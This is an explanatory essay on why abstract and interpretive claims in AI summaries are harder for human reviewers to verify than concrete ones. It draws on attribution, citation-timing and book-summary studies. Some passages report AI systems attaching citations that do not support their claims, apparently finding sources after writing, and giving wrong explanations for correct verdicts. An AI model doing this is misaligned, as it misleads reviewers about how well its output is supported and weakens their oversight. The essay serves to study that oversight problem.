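# Why abstract AI outputs are harder for people to check than concrete ones, and what that means for human oversight

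## Abstract and concrete claims, and what it takes to check one

People use large language models, which are AI systems trained on very large amounts of text, to digest documents they would otherwise have to read themselves. The output usually mixes details, such as the month in which somebody resigned, with interpretations, such as why a whole group of people resigned. A reader can often check a detail in a few minutes, but checking an interpretation takes longer, and it can be hard to tell when the check is finished.

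This matters for human oversight, in which people review what an AI system produces and correct it before anyone acts on it. Reviewers increasingly check output about material they have not read. *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025) describes a commercial tool that answers business questions about a company's calls and chats with customers, such as why customers chose a certain insurance plan. The tool analyses a sample of conversations and returns a report of one-sentence claims, most of which interpret a conversation instead of repeating words from it. "Deep research" systems do something similar with outside sources, searching for information in many steps and then writing long reports. *DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes these systems as an emerging core technology in academia and industry.

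Even a few interpretations can matter. *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of AI dialogues that reduce belief in conspiracy theories, sorted the claims GPT-4 made in them. Specific empirical claims made up 47.4%, general or underspecified ones 15.2%, and logical inferences only 4.1%. A workplace summary with a similar mix could still have an inference as its headline, which is the part a busy reader remembers.

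### Source, claim and support

The *source* is the text or set of records on which a model's output should rest. *Checking* a claim, or verifying it, means comparing it with the source to decide whether the source supports it. In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) proposed a simple test for support, which consists of putting "according to the source" in front of the claim and seeing whether the sentence is still right. In their formal version, a statement *s*, read as of a time *t*, is attributable to a set of passages *P* if a generic hearer would affirm "According to *P*, *s*" with a chosen level of confidence. The time matters for statements like "he died over 15 years ago". Every part of the statement has to pass. Rashkin and colleagues also told their raters, the people they paid to judge model outputs, to fail a statement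 if its wording was misleading or it left out important context.

Support is different from truth. If a nurse misremembers the month she resigned, a summary that repeats her mistake is supported by the source but still false. Rashkin and colleagues left truth out on purpose, because truth also depends on how good the source is.

Under this definition, the verdict on a claim can depend on the "chosen level of confidence". *AttributionBench* (2024) includes instructions for an automated checker that lean towards rejecting any claim whose support requires significant interpretation beyond what the source clearly states. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025) includes instructions under which it is enough for the document to strongly imply the statement. The two thresholds will nearly always give the same verdict on a date, but they can easily give opposite verdicts on a claim about somebody's motives,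 so a label such as "supported" means little unless the reader knows which threshold the checker used.

A *concrete* claim is about a particular person, event, number or statement, and one passage can usually confirm or refute it. An *abstract* claim is about a theme, pattern, motive, cause or overall character, and it is more general than the passages it is based on. *Interpretive* claims are abstract claims that also require a judgement about what the source means beyond its literal wording.

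### The steps of a check

Suppose that a hospital holds exit interviews with forty nurses and has a language model summarise the transcripts. In the interviews, 23 nurses mention night shifts, 12 criticise managers and 8 say they trusted managers. The groups overlap, as they must, because the three figures add up to 43. The summary contains these claims:

- **Claim A:** "The nurse in interview 12 resigned in March after a dispute over night shifts."
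- **Claim B:** "Twenty-three of forty mentioned night shifts."
- **Claim C:** "Staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management."

A full check of any of them has six steps:

1. Understand the claim.
2. Work out what the source would have to contain if the claim were right.
3. Find the passages that bear on it.
4. Judge whether those passages suffice.
5. Look for evidence to the contrary.
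6. Accept the claim or correct it.

Claim A is quick to check. Its meaning is plain, as long as "after" means only that the dispute came first and not that it caused the resignation. To support the claim, the transcript would have to contain a resignation in March and an earlier dispute about night shifts. The claim names the interview, and a search for "March" or "night" should lead to the right lines. One or two sentences are enough to decide. Contrary evidence is unlikely to be anywhere except in the same interview, where the nurse might correct the date later. If she resigned in April, the checker changes one word. *SEVA* (2026), a work on automated checking, has a similar example in which the claim has "12 countries", the source has "8 different nations", and the fix is to change 12 to 8.

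Claim C is ambiguous. "Staff" could mean these forty nurses or everyone who left. "Management" could mean ward managers or the hospital's directors. "Mainly" could mean that most of the nurses left for this reason, or that it was the most common reason among several. Checkers who interpret these words differently are checking different claims. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, found the same problem with a social media post claiming that herbs help with "regulating the cycle". Some annotators took "regulating" to mean easing menstrual symptoms, while others took it to mean skipping menstruation.

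Rashkin and colleagues asked raters whether they understood the model's statement before showing them the source document, so that they couldn't use the source to work out what the statement meant. Raters who can see the source tend to fill the gaps in an unclear statement with what they have just read, and then judge that the statement matches the source.

If the checker reads Claim C as "most of these forty nurses left chiefly because they had lost trust in managers", the transcripts would have to show, for at least 21 nurses, that they once trusted their managers, that they stopped, and that this was their main reason for leaving. Hardly anyone says all of that in an interview. Searching for the word "trust" will turn up some of the eight nurses who said they *did* trust managers, and will miss a nurse who says "in the end I stopped reporting things". The checker therefore has to read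 every transcript, whereas with Claim A they knew where to look.

The checker then has to judge whether these counts support Claim C. Twelve nurses criticise managers, which doesn't prove that they had lost trust in them. Even if all twelve had, and left for that reason, Claim C would still need nine more nurses to reach 21, and those nine would have to be nurses who never openly criticised a manager. The 23 who mention night shifts suggest a rival explanation, but they may not have left because of the shifts, and some may have blamed managers for the rota. The counts therefore weigh against Claim C but don't quite refute it.

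Checkers often skip the search for contrary evidence, and sometimes the rules allow them to. *RARR* (2022), a paper on having language models research and revise their own statements, instructed raters to mark a sentence as fully attributable if any piece of evidence supported it, even if another contradicted it. This rule is reasonable for checking whether a fact has a citation, but applied to Claim C, it would let one angry interview outweigh the eight nurses who trusted their managers. *Where did you get that?* (2025) uses a safer design for statements in summaries. Its checkers answer separately whether a passage supports the statement and whether it refutes it, and they can answer yes to both.

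Claim C is also hard to correct, because it has no single wrong word to replace. The checker could replace the claim with "twelve of forty criticised managers, and eight said they trusted them". The interviews support that sentence, but it doesn't explain why the nurses left, which is presumably what the hospital wanted to know. Changing "mainly" to "partly" keeps the explanation but weakens it so much that almost any set of exit interviews would support it.

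### Scattered, vague and inferred

Claim B helps show what makes Claim C hard to check, because it shares only one of Claim C's difficulties, which is that the evidence is *scattered*. No single passage in the forty transcripts contains the number 23, so someone has to go through all of them, and could easily miss a nurse who complains about "the late rota". Still, the checker knows what to look for and knows that the job is over after the fortieth transcript. Rashkin and colleagues give a smaller example, in which a source lists the running times of the three *Lord of the Rings* films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a summary gives the total as 558. The sum is right, but even here the checker has to know that these three films make up the trilogy.

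In *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024) make a related distinction for tasks that involve long texts, between *scope*, how much of the text a task requires, and *dispersion*, how hard the necessary information is to find. Counting the syllables in a document, for example, requires every line, but no line is difficult. Their definition of dispersion covers both information that is thinly spread and information that is obscurely expressed. For checking, it is better to treat these separately, because a good search tool helps people find thinly spread information but does little when the information is obscurely expressed.

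Wording is *vague* when a claim can remain unsettled after all the evidence is in. Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, contrasts "Mary has 11 siblings", which can be settled by counting, with "Mary has many siblings", which can stay unclear even when everyone knows the number. "Mainly" is vague in the same way. Suppose each nurse had written down her chief reason for leaving, and 18 of the forty wrote "distrust of managers" while the rest gave a dozen other reasons. Some readers would accept "mainly" and others would not, and no further interview would settle it. "Trust" is vague in another way, because it has several dimensions, and a nurse may believe that her manager is honest but doubt that he is competent. A general word need not be vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "prime number", which covers infinitely many cases but has no borderline ones.

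A checker has to *infer* meaning when the source contains the evidence for a claim but not the claim itself, which can happen even within a single sentence. A nurse who says "I stopped reporting things" may have lost trust in her manager, or she may have been tired or already leaving her job. The checker has her exact words, but neither they nor a stricter definition of "trust" would show which explanation is right. In the insurance conversations that Shin and colleagues studied, one claim was that a customer had chosen a plan because of its comprehensive coverage. The customer had said they were happy with the coverage. Some evaluators took that as the reason, while others thought the customer's house move was the more likely one.

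Claim C has all three difficulties. Its evidence is spread across forty transcripts, "mainly" and "trust" are vague, and a checker has to infer both the loss of trust and its causal role. A remedy for one difficulty may not help with the others.

### What "abstract" does not mean

An abstract claim is easy to confuse with *abstractive* text, a technical term for text that rewords, condenses or combines its source, as opposed to *extractive* text, which quotes it. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) describes several grades between quotation and free rewriting. These grades describe how a text relates to the words of its source, not how general its content is. "She quit in spring following a row about nights" entirely rewords interview 12 but is still a concrete claim. If one nurse said "nobody here trusts management any more", the summary could quote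 her exactly, and the quotation would be as abstract as Claim C. It would pass the test if introduced with "according to the nurse in interview 30", but not with "according to the interviews".

A claim's length also has little to do with how abstract it is. "Morale collapsed" is abstract even though it is only two words long. A paragraph of names and dates can be concrete throughout, even if it is tedious to check.

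Other things being equal, a less specific claim is more likely to be true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. "Some nurses were unhappy with something at work" is abstract and almost certainly right. Claim C is riskier because it doesn't only leave out the detail of forty interviews. It also adds a cause, and a ranking of that cause above the others, that may not be in the interviews.

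### Judging a claim and showing the evidence

A person can be right to believe something without being able to produce the evidence for it. In *Concepts of Epistemic Justification* (1985), the philosopher William Alston distinguishes being justified, which is a state a person is in, from justifying a belief, which is something a person does. Someone who sees milk on the table is justified in believing it is there, though they have done nothing to show it.

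The line that convinces someone checking a concrete claim is usually also the line they can show to somebody else. With an abstract claim, the checker can be convinced without having such a line. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), people checked summaries of novels they had already read. One of them could tell at once whether an abstract claim was true but struggled to find a quotation that proved it. Similarly, an experienced ward sister who had sat through all forty interviews might dismiss Claim C at once, with good reason, but struggle to find a quotation that disproved it.

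The person reviewing a summary has usually not gone through the material it covers, so they depend on evidence that somebody else lays out. A fluent explanation from the model is a poor substitute for that evidence. *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) gives a made-up example in which a model wrongly decides that a moderator should remove an online comment. The model explains that the comment contains a swear word, which is a personal attack. That sounds plausible, but quoting the comment shows that it praises the barbecue at a new restaurant.

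Researchers who use AI to analyse interviews already insist on seeing the interviewees' words. In *Human-AI Collaborative Inductive Thematic Analysis* (2026), one coder had the AI tool add the transcript and line number to every phrase it picked out. Another rejected a near-quotation and insisted on the exact wording, "it is easy to remain stagnant there". *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026), a large study of what software developers want from AI, let models suggest themes but left the final interpretation to people. A line number is enough to support a single phrase, or Claim A. To support Claim C in the same way, someone would have to gather passages from across the forty transcripts, including evidence against the claim, and argue for how much each passage should count.

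## How rewording and condensing a source slows the checker

Checking takes longer when a text rewords its source, even if the claim is concrete and the right passage is already on the screen. The best measurements of this come from Worledge and colleagues, who produced cited answers that followed their sources' wording to varying degrees and timed people checking them.

### Five kinds of cited answer

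Worledge and colleagues define each kind by how a sentence, *u*, relates to the set of quotes it cites, *Q*. Each kind gives the checker a task that the previous kind did not.

- *Extract.* The answer is a list of passages copied from the sources, so *u* is identical to its quote. The checker reads the passage and has no rewording to assess.
- *Quotation.* The answer strings together word-for-word quotes with a few linking words. The sentence and its quotes are equivalent (*Q* ⇔ *u*). The checker now has to make sure that each quote means the same in its new place as it did in the source.
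- *Paraphrase.* The sentence is still equivalent to its quotes (*Q* ⇔ *u*), but the words are different. The checker can no longer match strings of words and has to compare meanings.
- *Entailed text.* The quotes imply the sentence (*Q* ⇒ *u*), but the sentence may say less than they do. It can drop details, combine quotes and draw conclusions. The checker has to follow the reasoning, often across several sources.
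- *Free abstractive text.* The quotes imply only some of what the sentence says. The checker has to work out which part the citations cover, then look elsewhere for the rest.

Even an exact quote can mislead. One answer in the study quoted the statement that the right to property in India is a legal right but not a fundamental one. The statement came from a quiz that asked students to judge whether each statement was correct or incorrect.

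Another question asked whether the directors of two films, *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division*, came from the same country. The quoted answer has two quotes for each film. The first pair describes an Argentine film directed by Enrique Dawi, and Dawi as an Argentine director. The second pair describes a British, German and Hungarian film directed by Reg Traviss, and Traviss as a British director. The quotes contain all the facts needed, but the reader has to work out from them that the directors came from different countries.

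The paraphrased answer is just as long and doesn't state the conclusion either. It credits Dawi with contributions to Argentine cinema and Traviss with work in the British film industry. That doesn't mean quite the same thing as the quotes, because the question was about where the directors came from, and a Chilean could contribute to Argentine cinema. A checker has to read closely to notice the change.

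The entailed answer is "No", followed by one sentence naming an Argentine director and a British one. It is the most useful of the three answers, but it cites only the first, third and fourth quotes, and Dawi's nationality is in the second. The first quote describes the film as Argentine, which doesn't establish its director's nationality. The answer is right and the facts are simple, but a checker who follows all three citations still can't confirm that Dawi was Argentine.

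### Timing the checkers

The study used 480 questions of four kinds: ordinary Google searches, searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, questions that require facts from several sources, and medical questions. GPT-4 wrote a quoted answer to each question, then rewrote it as a paraphrase, entailed text and free abstractive text. All four versions started from the same quotes, so their checking times are easier to compare.

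Including the extracts, that made five systems. In the sixth, GPT-4 answered without any sources, and Vertex, a Google tool, then searched for passages to cite. The seventh was the publicly available version of Google's Gemini in August and September 2024.

Thirty-one paid raters saw one sentence at a time, with the cited quotes highlighted in their sources, and decided whether the sources together supported everything in the sentence. Worledge and colleagues divided each checking time by the same rater's average for sentences from quoted answers, so that slow readers wouldn't distort the comparison. No rater checked citations in two versions of the answer to the same question, since the second check would have been quicker.

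Paraphrasing alone added over 40% to the checking time. Sentences from GPT-4 with Vertex took up to three times as long to check as quoted ones. The table gives other figures from the study, and its last two columns are calculated from the study's counts of faulty sentences.

| Kind of answer | Words per answer | Citations per cited sentence | Sentences without full support | Sentences with partial support only |
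|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotation | 57 | 1.19 | 10% | 3% |
| Paraphrase | 60 | 1.33 | 11% | 7% |
| Entailed text | 33 | 1.90 | 15% | 10% |
| Free abstractive text | 38 | 1.75 | 24% | 12% |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 34 | 3.14 | 57% | 12% |
| Gemini (2024) | 48 | 1.00 | 83% | 9% |

The faults also become harder to see. When a sentence in a quoted answer lacked full support, it usually had no citation at all, which a checker notices at a glance. In entailed answers, two thirds of the faulty sentences had citations that supported only part of the sentence. To discover that, the checker has to read every cited passage and track which parts of the sentence none of them supports.

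### What accounts for the delay

Unsupported sentences take longer to check, and answers that departed further from the source had more of them. But Worledge and colleagues found that even fully supported sentences took longer to check the further the answer departed from the source.

Sentence length doesn't explain much either. Entailed answers had 42% fewer words and 44% fewer sentences than quoted ones, so their sentences were about the same length. Paraphrased sentences were roughly an eighth longer than quoted ones, which may explain a little of the extra 40%.

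The number of citations matters more. It rose from 1.19 per cited sentence in quoted answers to 3.14 with Vertex, and reading three passages takes longer than reading one. This could explain a good part of the threefold delay. It explains much less of the delay from paraphrasing, where citations rose by only 12%. Gemini never gave more than one citation per sentence, yet its sentences took longer to check than any of the versions GPT-4 rewrote from quotes.

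One possible reason is that Gemini found some of its sources after it had written the answer. Three quarters of the faulty Gemini citations that Worledge and colleagues examined led to passages that shared keywords with the sentence but were irrelevant to it. A checker may have to read such a passage, and some of the text around it, before rejecting it. The figures for Gemini and for GPT-4 with Vertex are the least reliable, because only 14 of the 31 raters took part in that later round.

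Time per sentence makes condensed answers look slower to check than they are, because they have fewer sentences. Worledge and colleagues also compared times for whole answers, though these results were noisier. Entailed and free answers took about as long to check as quoted ones, or longer, despite being at least a third shorter. Condensing a source therefore gave raters less to read without reducing their checking time. Paraphrased answers did badly on this measure because they were as long as quoted answers and had no exact wording to match.

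These times probably understate how long checking takes outside the study, because the raters had the relevant quotes highlighted, while an ordinary reader often gets a link to a whole page.

### Why useful answers are harder to check

The raters also scored how useful each answer seemed, without seeing its citations. Perceived usefulness rose by over 200% from the extracts to GPT-4 with Vertex, while the share of sentences with full support fell by more than half. (Raters scored from 1 to 3, and an average on that scale can't more than triple, so the first figure presumably comes from rescaled scores.)

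The trade-off is hard to avoid because the changes that make an answer useful are often the ones a checker has to examine. Of the low-scoring quoted answers, 53% of those to questions that needed several sources gave the premises without the conclusion, and 72% of those meant for a third-grader were in an unsuitable style. Only rewriting can fix either fault. A page of quotations from the forty exit interviews would be easy to check, but the hospital would still have to work out why the nurses left.

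However, the raters often had no way to know whether an answer was true, so some of the increase in perceived usefulness may have come from convincing but unsupported text.

Worledge and colleagues recommend matching the kind of answer to the task. They suggest extracts and quotations for lawyers searching legal documents, paraphrase or entailed text for simplifying medical records, and free text for brainstorming. One answer can also mix these, quoting the important points and writing the rest more freely. That works well when the important point is a fact, but in a summary like the hospital's it is the interpretation, and there may be nothing to quote.

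### Google's AI Overviews in 2026

Google has replaced the 2024 version of Gemini more than once since then. Its most widely read cited answers are now AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by submitting trending searches. An AI model split the overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, short statements of a single fact, and compared each one with the text of the pages its overview cited. Two people reviewed 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

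The cited pages failed to support 11.0% of the claims. They didn't mention 7.0% of all claims, a cited page contradicted another 2.7%, and the pages disagreed with each other about 1.4%. The true rate may be lower, because Xu and colleagues didn't collect social media pages. If those pages supported every doubtful claim they could have, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

Some of the errors come from small changes in wording. One overview said Artemis II, a crewed space mission, orbits the Moon, but the cited source said the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit.

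The two studies used different tests, so their figures of 83% and 11% don't show a fall since 2024. Worledge and colleagues asked whether a sentence's own citations supported all of it, while Xu and colleagues accepted support for a single fact from any page the overview cited. The median overview cited eight pages, so a person checking one fact by hand might have to open all eight.

A later audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker support. It put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026 and estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the checkable cited statements (95% confidence interval 45% to 69%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview said to keep the child awake, which none of the cited pages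 advised.

Health was the best category in the earlier audit, with support for 95% of claims, so the subject doesn't explain the gap. Agnoli and colleagues point out that their questions were harder and that they used a different automated checker. Statement length probably matters too. Their statements averaged about 40 words, enough for several facts, and a statement fails if any one of its facts lacks support. If each fact has an 89% chance of support and the chances are independent, a statement with four facts will pass only 63% of the time. The two results are therefore closer than they look. Most single facts have support somewhere on the cited pages, but a long sentence answering a difficult question often contains one that doesn't.

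More accurate answers aren't necessarily easier to check. The AI company Oumi tested Google's AI Overviews with 4,326 searches taken from a set of short factual questions. Search Engine Land reported that the overviews' accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. But the share of correct answers that the linked pages didn't fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. A Google spokesperson quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews* said the study "has serious holes".

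Agnoli and colleagues used Oumi's checking software and found it stricter than human coders, so 56% may be too high. That strictness is less likely to explain the increase, unless Gemini 3 rewords its sources more and the software penalises rewording. Agnoli and colleagues also found no relation between how well an overview's citations supported it and how accurate it was. They suggest that the model may write largely from what it learned in training and find citations afterwards, as GPT-4 with Vertex did. Checking such an answer against its citations doesn't show a reader how the model reached it.

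### Rewording and abstractness

The timing study is only partly relevant to abstract claims, because it varied how answers were worded and not how general they were. The answer about the two directors, for example, is concrete in every version. Claim C, that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management, would count as free abstractive text, because no set of quotes from the interviews implies it. A sentence with an invented date would also count, though it poses a very different problem for a checker.

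Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, propose finer distinctions than grounded or ungrounded. They gave four commercial AI systems a report from an invented company, Acme, and asked for its revenue. One system gave only the figure, $847.2 million, another quoted the report's words around it, a third rounded it to "over $847 million", and the fourth paraphrased the report. A checker can compare any of these answers with one line of the report. If the question is "Is Acme doing well?", the answer depends on what the system counts as doing well and which parts of the report it uses as evidence, so no single line can confirm it.

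Sarkar and colleagues want interfaces to show readers whether a sentence is a quotation, a paraphrase, a deduction or an inference that relies on further assumptions. They haven't tested the idea with readers, and they acknowledge that the last category could end up including the others, since almost any inference relies on some unstated assumption. Even "an animal sat on the mat" follows from "the cat sat on the mat" only if the reader knows that cats are animals.

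Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which people check AI claims against a source and the claims differ only in abstractness, not in length or amount of evidence. Researchers could show everyone the same two interview passages, then ask some people to check "both nurses asked for fewer night shifts" and others to check "both nurses felt taken for granted".

The closest evidence comes from psychology. In *The non-stop road from concrete to abstract*, 26 students listened to sentences and pressed a button to say whether each one made sense. When the sentences were sensible, the students took 713 milliseconds on average to judge concrete ones and 787 milliseconds, about 10% longer, to judge abstract ones. When the sentences were nonsensical, the times did not reliably differ. The students had no source to consult, so the experiment covers only the first step of checking a claim,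 which is understanding it.

The delay may come from missing context rather than abstractness itself. *How to systematically and quantifiably remove meaning?* (2026) describes a theory that abstract words are harder because people have less context for them in memory. When researchers choose concrete and abstract words with equally available context, the difference often disappears. If checking works similarly, abstract claims should be easier for people who already know the material, such as the ward sister who sat through all forty interviews, than for a reviewer who has only the summary and a few linked passages.

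## Claims about a whole text that no single passage can settle

Claim A, about the nurse who resigned in March, depends on one transcript, while Claim C, that staff left mainly because they had lost trust in management, is about all forty interviews. No single line can settle Claim C. A checker may understand a claim like this and know the material well, but still not know which passages to look at or when to stop looking.

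### How much a checker has to read

How much a checker must read depends partly on the claim's logical form. One passage is enough to confirm that some nurse mentioned pay, but refuting it requires reading every interview. The reverse holds for "no nurse mentioned pay". Claims about most of the nurses take a lot of reading to confirm or refute. The table shows the fewest interviews that could settle each claim if the checker happened to open the right ones.

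| Claim | Fewest interviews to confirm it | Fewest interviews to refute it |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse in interview 12 resigned in March | 1 | 1 |
| At least one nurse mentioned pay | 1 | 40 |
| No nurse mentioned pay | 40 | 1 |
| Most of the nurses left chiefly because they had lost trust in managers | 21 | 20 |

The last row is based on one reading of Claim C. Twenty nurses who left for other reasons would refute that reading, because the remaining twenty aren't a majority. The row is also correct only if each transcript makes the nurse's chief reason clear, which few exit interviews do.

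Some claims describe a text's overall character, such as "the interviews are bitter in tone". Nobody has defined how many bitter remarks make forty interviews bitter, so the checker stops when they feel satisfied or run out of time.

### Readers who already knew the book

The fullest record of people checking claims like these comes from Kim and colleagues, who hired 14 people who had read recent books for pleasure to check AI-generated summaries of 26 of those books. Nearly all were novels, and most came out in 2023 or 2024, so they were unlikely to be in the models' training data.

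Five models from early 2024 summarised each book, and GPT-4 split the summaries into 3,158 short claims. The readers marked each claim as supported, unsupported, partly supported or impossible to verify, and gave quotations as evidence. They could view the full text on screen and search it by keyword. Checking the five summaries of one book took about 11 hours, or a little over five minutes per claim, even though the reader already knew the book.

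The readers marked only about 2% of the claims as impossible to verify, and they found something to quote for all but 107. But the quotations often didn't prove much. One reader found some claims so general that 20 or 30 quotations would have fitted. For a claim that a book was about a private investigator's many cases in Africa, this reader could have quoted the entire book as evidence.

One reader could judge abstract claims at once but struggled to prove them. For claims such as "The book grapples with the scars of colonialism", the reader explained that themes were mostly implicit in the text. Another reader had the same trouble with claims about writing style and intent, for which "an accurate citation would be the whole book."

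If an AI claims that a book is about colonialism, a citation to the whole book is correct but useless to anyone who hasn't read it. A citation to a single page is easier to check, but it can only show that colonialism comes up on that page.

### What the errors were about

Kim and colleagues analysed 205 of the claims that readers had marked as unsupported. They labelled each one by its subject and by the reasoning needed to refute it, and a claim could have several labels. Of the reasoning labels, 50.2% were indirect, meaning that the reader had to combine several pieces of information or argue that the book offered no support for the claim. Another 36.8% were direct, requiring only a single step. The rest involved a subjective judgement or information from outside the story.

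Of the labels, 38.6% concerned the state of a character or relationship, 31.5% events, 11.2% causes and effects, 11.2% "high-level" matters such as themes, setting and narrative structure, and 7.5% characters' thoughts.

These percentages are shares of the errors, so 11.2% is not the error rate for high-level claims. Calculating that rate requires the number of high-level claims among all 3,158, which the paper doesn't give. High-level errors may be a small share because the summaries were mostly plot, because vague claims are usually true, or because readers accepted doubtful claims about themes when they couldn't disprove them. The paper also doesn't give checking times by type of claim.

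Some of the vaguest statements never reached the readers because GPT-4 skipped them when it extracted the claims. In a sample of 20 summaries, it skipped 3.8% of the sentences, and most of those were generic, such as one about a narrative full of "intrigue, danger, and treacherous encounters".

Direct evidence was enough to refute 46.5% of the errors about events, 30.6% of those about causes and effects, and only 16.7% of the high-level ones. The last figure is rough because it comes from just 36 errors, but the ranking is what one would expect. One line can show that a summary gets the location of a party wrong, but when a summary called a novel non-linear, the reader had to know the order of events throughout the book to answer that it was "largely linear".

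### Citing something that isn't there

Many of the readers' objections were that a summary claimed something the book never showed, which left no passage to quote as evidence. One summary said that a character named Juniper admired another writer, and the reader replied that no part of the book showed this. Another called a retired spy a skilled assassin, and the reader found nothing in the book to support it.

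In an appendix to the paper, Kim and colleagues report how often readers quoted something for every part of their reason for rejecting a claim. Readers did so in only 52% or 56% of cases (the paper gives both figures). In about 35% of cases the quotations covered part of the reason, and in about 8% there were none. In roughly 27% of all cases, quotations were missing because the reader couldn't find anything in the book relevant to the point. These were all of the cases without quotations and just over half of the partial ones.

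Even the quotations that matched a reader's reasons often weren't enough for somebody who hadn't read the book to check the claim. One cause is that the claims name characters while the quotations often use "he" or "she", so the reader would have had to copy out a much longer passage to show who was meant. Kim and colleagues concluded that collecting self-contained, sufficient evidence for every claim would be much harder, and sometimes impossible.

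In *PRELUDE*, Yu, Chung and colleagues (2025) had AI models invent short back-stories for characters in 13 well-known books, then asked people who had read the books several times whether each back-story was consistent with the book. Of the 361 inconsistent back-stories, 267 conflicted with the book as a whole rather than with one detail.

In one back-story, Eustace Scrubb, from the Narnia books, is born in London. One line in the book refutes this by giving his birthplace as Cambridge. In another, Faria, the learned prisoner in *The Count of Monte Cristo*, becomes an expert on poisons by studying an Indian medical text. The annotators rejected it mainly because Faria never shows this expertise in the novel. In a third, a hermit teaches a general in *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* to march at magical speed. No event in the novel contradicts this, but the novel is largely realistic and none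 of its generals uses magic.

The absence of something from a text counts as evidence only if the text would have mentioned it if it were true. A novelist who makes a character an expert on poisons will probably show it. But a nurse may say nothing about her manager in an exit interview because nobody asked. Before treating her silence as evidence for or against Claim C, a checker would need to know what the interviewer asked.

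Checkers can also explain a conflict away. In trials, Yu and colleagues noticed annotators imagining unseen events to reconcile a back-story with the novel, so they added a rule against it. Someone defending Claim C could suppose that the eight nurses who said they trusted their managers were only being polite. That may be true of some of them, but a checker who can assume it of all eight can't find any evidence against the claim.

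### Giving a model quotations or the whole book

Kim and colleagues also tried to automate the checking. They took 723 claims from seven of the shorter books and asked models to judge each claim from different amounts of evidence. Readers had marked 69 of the claims as unsupported and the rest as supported. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. For unsupported claims, a high score means the model caught most of them and wrongly flagged few supported ones.

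| Evidence given to the model | Model | F1, unsupported claims | F1, supported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Quotations chosen by the readers | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.26 | 0.68 |
| Five passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.39 | 0.93 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.58 | 0.96 |

The readers' quotations helped the model no more than a keyword search did, even though the readers knew the book and had already reached a verdict. A likely reason is that the quotations were short and the readers were relying on everything else they remembered. A reviewer who gets a summary with a few linked quotations may similarly lack the context needed to check it.

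Checking claims against the whole book worked best, but even then Claude 3 Opus was too unreliable at spotting unsupported claims to replace the readers. About 75% of the unsupported claims that the two models wrongly accepted took several steps of reasoning to refute, compared with 63% of all the unsupported claims in those books. This method was also expensive, at about $1.50 per claim with Claude.

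### Pairs of true and false claims

The models in that test are long out of date, and so are those in the best-known follow-up, *One Thousand and One Pairs* (Karpinska, Thai and colleagues, 2024). For that study, readers wrote 1,001 pairs of claims about 67 books, nearly all of them new novels. Each pair consists of a true claim and a slightly altered, false version of it. A model reads the book, judges each claim separately, and gets credit only if it is right about both, so guessing would score 25%.

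The website for the NoCha test gives an example from the fantasy novel *The Tainted Cup*. The true claim is that a character fails to work out what type of portal a key opens, and the false one is that she succeeds. The "key" is really a cure for a poison, so there is no portal to identify. A checker who had read only the scene where somebody finds the key couldn't know that.

For 121 of the pairs, annotators recorded how much of the book a person would need in order to decide. The table's third column shows the average for six commercial models that had the whole book. The last two columns are for GPT-4o when it had only the 5 or 50 passages that best matched the claim in a keyword search.

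| Evidence needed | Share of pairs | Models with the whole book | GPT-4o, 5 passages | GPT-4o, 50 passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One or two sentences | 12.4% | 59.8% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| A longer passage | 39.7% | 47.6% | 22.9% | 45.8% |
| The whole book | 47.9% | 41.6% | 25.9% | 41.4% |

The top row covers only 15 pairs, so its figures are rough. Still, on claims about the whole book, a model given five passages did no better than guessing. Given fifty passages, about 17% of a book on average, GPT-4o still got fewer than half of these pairs right. *NovelHopQA* (2025), which tested models on questions about novels, likewise found that accuracy fell as questions required more steps of reasoning and as the text got longer.

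The models also sometimes gave incorrect explanations for correct verdicts. Karpinska and colleagues examined the explanations that five of the models gave for correct verdicts and found errors in 17% of the best model's explanations and 66% of the worst model's.

People who had read the books found the task easy. When second readers checked 152 of the claims, they agreed with the original label on 148 (97.4%). However, Karpinska and colleagues had reviewed all the pairs and sorted out any claims that looked subjective. Their whole-book claims are mostly about plot and have definite answers, even though the evidence is scattered. Readers would probably agree less about a claim like "the book grapples with the scars of colonialism", because they could differ over what "grapples" means.

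### Newer models and newer tests

GPT-4o had the best overall score in 2024, with 55.8% of pairs right. By August 2025, models had largely mastered the public part of the test, according to Yu and colleagues. That part uses classic novels, which the models had probably read in training along with much commentary on them. Success on it therefore doesn't show how well a model would check claims about forty interviews it had never seen.

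On Yu and colleagues' back-story task, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an F1 score of 65.1 out of 100 when working from memory, without the text of the book. People scored 81.7 on a subset of the cases. When the model was given 40 retrieved passages, its score fell to 60.7, so retrieving more evidence doesn't always help.

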